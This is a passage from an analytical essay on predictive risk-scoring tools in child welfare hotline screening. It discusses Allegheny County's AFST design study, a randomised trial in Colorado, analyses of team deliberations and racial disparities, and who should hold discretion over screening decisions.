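C7 wanted to know how often supervisors followed the screener's recommendations, and imagined turning the results into a friendly contest for best worker. The county could provide this comparison without waiting two years for an outcome. But it measures agreement, so a screener could win by guessing what the supervisor wants.

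Takeaway 11 is to give workers the time, space and incentives to benefit from feedback. A promise of confidentiality was not enough for S1 and C2. Giving managers no access to individual records would probably help, but they would then lose a way to find workers who need support.

### When is a screening decision a good one?

Feedback also needs a way to tell good decisions from bad ones. The last sketch compared each decision with later placements and re-referrals. By this measure, a screen-in looks right if either follows, and a screen-out looks right if neither does.

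C7 did not like this. Placement is usually the harshest thing the agency does, and when workers screen in a family for investigation, they hope to prevent it. But C7 could also feel good about a placement if the child had been in a severe situation. A placement can therefore mean that the agency protected a child or that it failed to help a family in time.

Suppose the county investigates Family B, the mother gets treatment for her drinking, and nobody reports the family again. The sketch would count the screen-in as a mistake because no placement or re-referral followed. If the county investigates Family A, finds nothing wrong, and the angry neighbour calls again a month later, the sketch would count that screen-in as correct. Kawakami and colleagues cite earlier work by Coston and colleagues on the general problem that a decision can change the outcome people later use to judge it.

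Professional evaluators have faced the same difficulty. In 2019 Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a screen-in as accurate if the agency took further action after investigating, or if it took none and a new referral arrived within 60 days. They reasoned that the new referral might indicate a continuing problem that the screener had been right to notice. This rule would also credit the second investigation of Family A's feud.

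In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) followed families for 180 days after a screen-in and treated fewer new referrals and removals as a sign that the agency had chosen families it could help. The removal rate over that period was 2.7 percentage points lower than before the county adopted the AFST. The evaluators counted this as an improvement, although they could not fully separate the tool's effect from policy changes and the pandemic. By the measure in the design sketch, the same fall would mean that workers were making worse decisions.

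S2 suggested counting only placements and re-referrals within 90 days of the decision, because over a longer period families change in ways no screener could foresee. S2 gave the example of a single mother who dies, leaving a child who needs placement. A 90-day limit would be fairer to workers, but it would miss much of the slow decline that the two-year prediction target was meant to show them. It also wouldn't resolve C7's objection, because an investigation can prevent a placement within 90 days too.

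Takeaway 12 is to develop measures of both how workers reach a decision and what follows, based on the outcomes workers are trying to achieve. A reviewer could check, for example, whether the screener read Family A's four earlier reports before making a recommendation. This avoids blaming the screener for later events, though a careful process can still end in a bad decision. Hospital injury records could provide an outcome that depends less on the agency's choices.

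Takeaway 13 is to involve workers directly in designing these evaluations. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* describes plans to do this through work on training materials, and to use that work to learn how workers thought the county should measure good decisions. Workers should not set the standard alone, since they have an interest in one they can meet. But in one interview during a working day, C7 and S2 found serious faults in a measure that researchers commonly use.

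## Are decisions better when workers keep discretion over the score?

Most of the 13 takeaways concern a single sketch. More broadly, Kawakami and colleagues propose that an agency could treat a tool like the AFST as a means of communication, because workers had wanted to put what they knew about a family into the score and pass the result to a supervisor. The software would start from the county's records, the screener would add what the records leave out, and the supervisor would get a short summary of both.

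Kawakami and colleagues think an agency should settle the disagreement over what the model should predict before it improves the interface. Until then, a better display may not help the agency benefit fully from either the workers' judgment or the model's predictions.

They also consider whether the tool is unnecessary, since many workers doubted that families can be compared at all and already corrected for the tool's errors. They answer that it could still help people gather information and work together, for instance by pointing out missing records. That seems right, but a county could do much of this without predicting anything.

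These proposals rest on interviews with 12 people at one hotline. Their long experience with the AFST could have biased the results either way. Being used to the tool might have led them to suggest milder changes, while years of daily frustration might have made them more critical. The researchers built no working prototypes, so they recorded what workers said they would do. People may not use a feature that sounds good, as when screeners mostly ignored Sibyl's sandbox. Finding out whether a score improves decisions requires comparing decisions made with and without it.

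### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a randomised trial in a large, unnamed county in Colorado. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. They randomly assigned each household to have a score available or not, and kept that assignment if someone reported the household again.

The tool was much like the AFST, with the same prediction target and 20-point scale. It used family history but not the current allegation. A team of about five workers heard the referral read aloud, one of them looked up the score, and the team talked until everyone agreed. The screen showed how often children with each score went into placement, but not why a particular family had its score. Workers could ignore the tool without penalty. They recorded a score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available.

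Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, not with placements. They counted six kinds of visit:

- high-priority admissions
- injuries
- avoidable emergency visits
- visits related to substance abuse or exposure
- confirmed maltreatment
- intentional injuries

For each kind of visit, they subtracted the control group's average and divided by its standard deviation, so that rare and common kinds had equal weight. They then averaged the six results and standardised the average to get a "harm index".

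The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when workers had access to the score (p = 0.046), with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a reduction of about 0.1 to almost no effect. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children, but this narrowly missed significance at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.068). The other five measures also fell, but not significantly.

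Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not the formula for combining them. The result was close enough to the significance threshold that a different formula could move it across. When they counted distinct hospital visits instead, the p-value was 0.100, although several other formulas gave results similar to the original. The trial is good evidence that the score helped, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

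The improvement seems to have come from teams choosing better which families to investigate, not from investigating more of them. Teams screened in about 30 percent of referrals, and access to the score did not significantly change this. Among children whom teams screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available (again just short of significance). Investigators, who did not use the scores, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6 percent in the control group.

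Teams with the score were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children than teams without it. Grimon and Mills suggest that by summarising a family's history, the score left teams more time to think about what had changed. The discussion notes offer some support for this. Teams with the score more often used words about time, such as "new" and "prior", and the benefits came almost entirely from complex referrals, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

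Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the tool, also supplied the scores and random assignments. The trial is part of a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who both helped build the AFST. Grimon and Mills work at other universities and got their outcome data from a hospital association, which reduces concern about a conflict of interest. A replication by people with no link to the developers would still be valuable.

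Evidence from many counties is less encouraging. Eiermann (2024) studied more than a million investigations in 121 US counties and found that adopting predictive tools did not reduce the chance of later confirmed maltreatment, though effects varied between counties. Both results could be right, since Grimon and Mills found a significant fall in hospital visits but not in re-referrals or removals.

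### Would the score have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They had to calculate this because the algorithm did not decide cases for any group in the trial. State law requires some investigations and rules out others, regardless of the score.

They imagined a rule that screens in the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, and applied it to the control group, whose teams had decided without seeing a score.

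| Team's decision | Rule's decision | Harm assumed under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Screen in | Screen in | The harm that occurred |
| Screen out | Screen out | The harm that occurred |
| Screen in | Screen out | The harm that occurred, as if cancelling the investigation did no damage |
| Screen out | Screen in | The harm that occurred, minus an assumed benefit from investigating |

Suppose a team screened out a child with a score of 19, and the child's harm index later reached 0.8. If an investigation lowers harm by 0.5, the child's index under the rule would be 0.3. Grimon and Mills repeated the calculation with many values for this reduction, and never let the index fall below that of a child with no hospital visits.

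The third row favours the rule, because some of those children probably needed the investigation. The teams who had the score still did better than the rule whenever the assumed benefit was less than one standard deviation, but the difference was "statistically indistinguishable" from zero. The abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is too strong for this result. A fairer reading is that the teams at least matched a generous estimate of what the score could do alone.

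A second calculation bears more directly on Allegheny County, where a score of 18 or more usually makes screen-in mandatory. In the control group, screened-out children with a score of 20 later experienced harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory rule might have helped them. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1, so a mandate would have added investigations for little further benefit. This is only a weak reason to doubt that Allegheny needs its threshold, because the estimate rests on few children and Allegheny's screeners do not decide in teams of five.

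### Do workers need explanations after all?

The trial supports giving workers a score and leaving the decision to them. It did not test any of the ten design concepts, but its results make the case for some of them less clear.

Workers in Allegheny wanted to know which factors produced a score. The Colorado teams got no such explanation, and children still seem to have benefited. Grimon and Mills suggest a simpler tool may work better because it gives busy people less to process. The Colorado model also predicted placement, the same target that Kawakami and colleagues wanted to reconsider. So a score may be useful before everyone agrees on what it should predict, as long as workers understand the target and can disagree with the result.

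Unlike Allegheny's workers, the Colorado teams knew what kind of information went into the model and knew that the model did not use the current allegation. An agency might be able to teach this without building a new interface.

Training does not always work, though. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, as part of a separate trial. Staff there had three hours of mandatory training, but some admitted they hadn't read the materials. Some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records.

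### What teams said when they saw the score

Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 Douglas County meetings, covering 207 referrals. Only some teams had access to the score. The transcripts have an advantage over the Allegheny interviews because they record workers making real decisions, although the workers knew researchers were filming them.

Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the share of children with each score who went into placement, but nobody discussed it. Similarly, S1 and S3 in Allegheny said they would read only the peak of the probability curve.

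Workers questioned a score only when it differed from the team's view, and then they looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. They said it gave too much weight to old events or to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. In one neglect case, a worker dismissed a score of 19 because the child had soap, did not seem malnourished and had got home from school. Only two decisions changed because of a high score, and scores were not significantly associated with decisions.

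Many of these objections were reasonable, since the model did lack the current report. But workers who look for missing context only when they dislike the score will also dismiss some scores that are right. The sketch that listed what the AFST could not take into account might help workers think through a case, but it could also give them an excuse to dismiss a score they dislike. An agency could reduce that risk by asking workers to consider the missing information when they agree with the score too.

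Timing may partly explain why the score changed so little in Douglas County when it helped elsewhere in Colorado. Douglas County told teams to look at the score after their initial discussion and assessment, when they already had a position to defend. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams saw the score before they deliberated. Allegheny's screeners also see it late, usually after forming an opinion. Neither trial tested the effect of timing, but changing it would cost much less than building most of the ten concepts.

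Eiermann and colleagues found that workers disputed particular scores from the tool but did not object in principle to scoring families. In Allegheny, by contrast, S3 rejected the idea of judging one family by what had happened to others, and several of S3's colleagues doubted that the county's records allow fair comparisons.

The setting may explain much of this difference. The Allegheny researchers showed workers three similar families and asked what they thought, which invites doubts about comparing families, while a Douglas County team had many referrals to process. Allegheny's workers had also used the AFST for years and knew that managers reviewed their overrides, whereas Douglas County's tool was new and did not require any particular decision. People can use a score every day and still have doubts they voice only when asked.

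### Did discretion reduce racial disparities?

Allegheny's workers often disagreed with the AFST, and their disagreements affected Black and white children differently. A 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The county then sent corrected data to the researchers, who reran every calculation for *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

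The table gives the new figures for referrals where the county had a choice. The row for scores of 18 or more comes from counts of children in each risk band.

| Who or what decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Score alone, 18 or more | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |
| Workers before the AFST | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
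| Workers with the AFST | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

In the study's main comparison, the gap was 17.9 points for the score alone and 7.1 points for workers using it. The score's gap depends on the cutoff, but it was larger than the workers' gap at either one. The workers said they looked at the whole referral and adjusted for the tool's limitations.

The reanalysis also reversed the finding that the score alone predicted outcomes more accurately than workers did. The score was 4.5 percentage points more accurate in the original paper, but 2 points less accurate with the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. That seems wise, since workers were not trying to predict placement.

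Comparing workers' decisions with the score alone matters if a county is considering automating those decisions. Allegheny County never intended to, and Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the AFST, call the comparison "purely theoretical". They instead studied whether the tool had changed workers' decisions. Before the county introduced it, referrals involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to be screened in than those involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points.

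Most of that reduction came from high-risk referrals, where the county's protocol limits workers' discretion by usually making screen-in the default. This is the best evidence against leaving everything to workers' discretion. But supervisors could still override the default, so this evidence does not support automating the decision either.

A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because one group of children may be at greater risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They still found a gap of 8.8 to 10.5 points before the AFST, so by their estimate differences in risk explain little of the gap.

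### Whose discretion is it?

Discretion gives workers power over families. A worker can send an investigator to a family's home, and the investigation can end with a court removing the child. GroupLens notes that an unwarranted investigation can be intrusive and damaging, and that more than half of Black children in the United States go through an investigation.

This objection comes from workshops that Logan Stapleton, Haiyi Zhu and colleagues held with 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it. They published the results in 2022 as *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*. Participants worried that predictive models would continue or worsen existing problems, and suggested alternatives that used little or no technology. In this view, an interface that helps workers justify their decisions could make an agency more persuasive without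 making it fairer to families.

The design study is open to this criticism. Kawakami and colleagues recommend that workers help choose the prediction target, define which cases are similar and decide how to evaluate decisions. They interviewed no families for the study, and none of them had been investigated by a child welfare agency.

The best reply is that taking discretion away from workers would give it to whoever chose the model and the cutoff, not to families. In Allegheny, a cutoff of 15 would have meant investigating many more Black children. Workers can also use discretion to protect a family. S1 wanted to discount a father's jail term from ten years earlier to spare the family an investigation that the score might have triggered.

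Workers also proposed limiting their own power with a written record of any change they made to a score. An agency could also let families see and challenge that record, though workers did not suggest this.

The reply is a good argument against automation, but it does not show that families have enough protection now. In the county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, families whom workers screen out often never learn that anyone reported them. They cannot correct a false report they do not know about, and that report may raise their score the next time someone calls.
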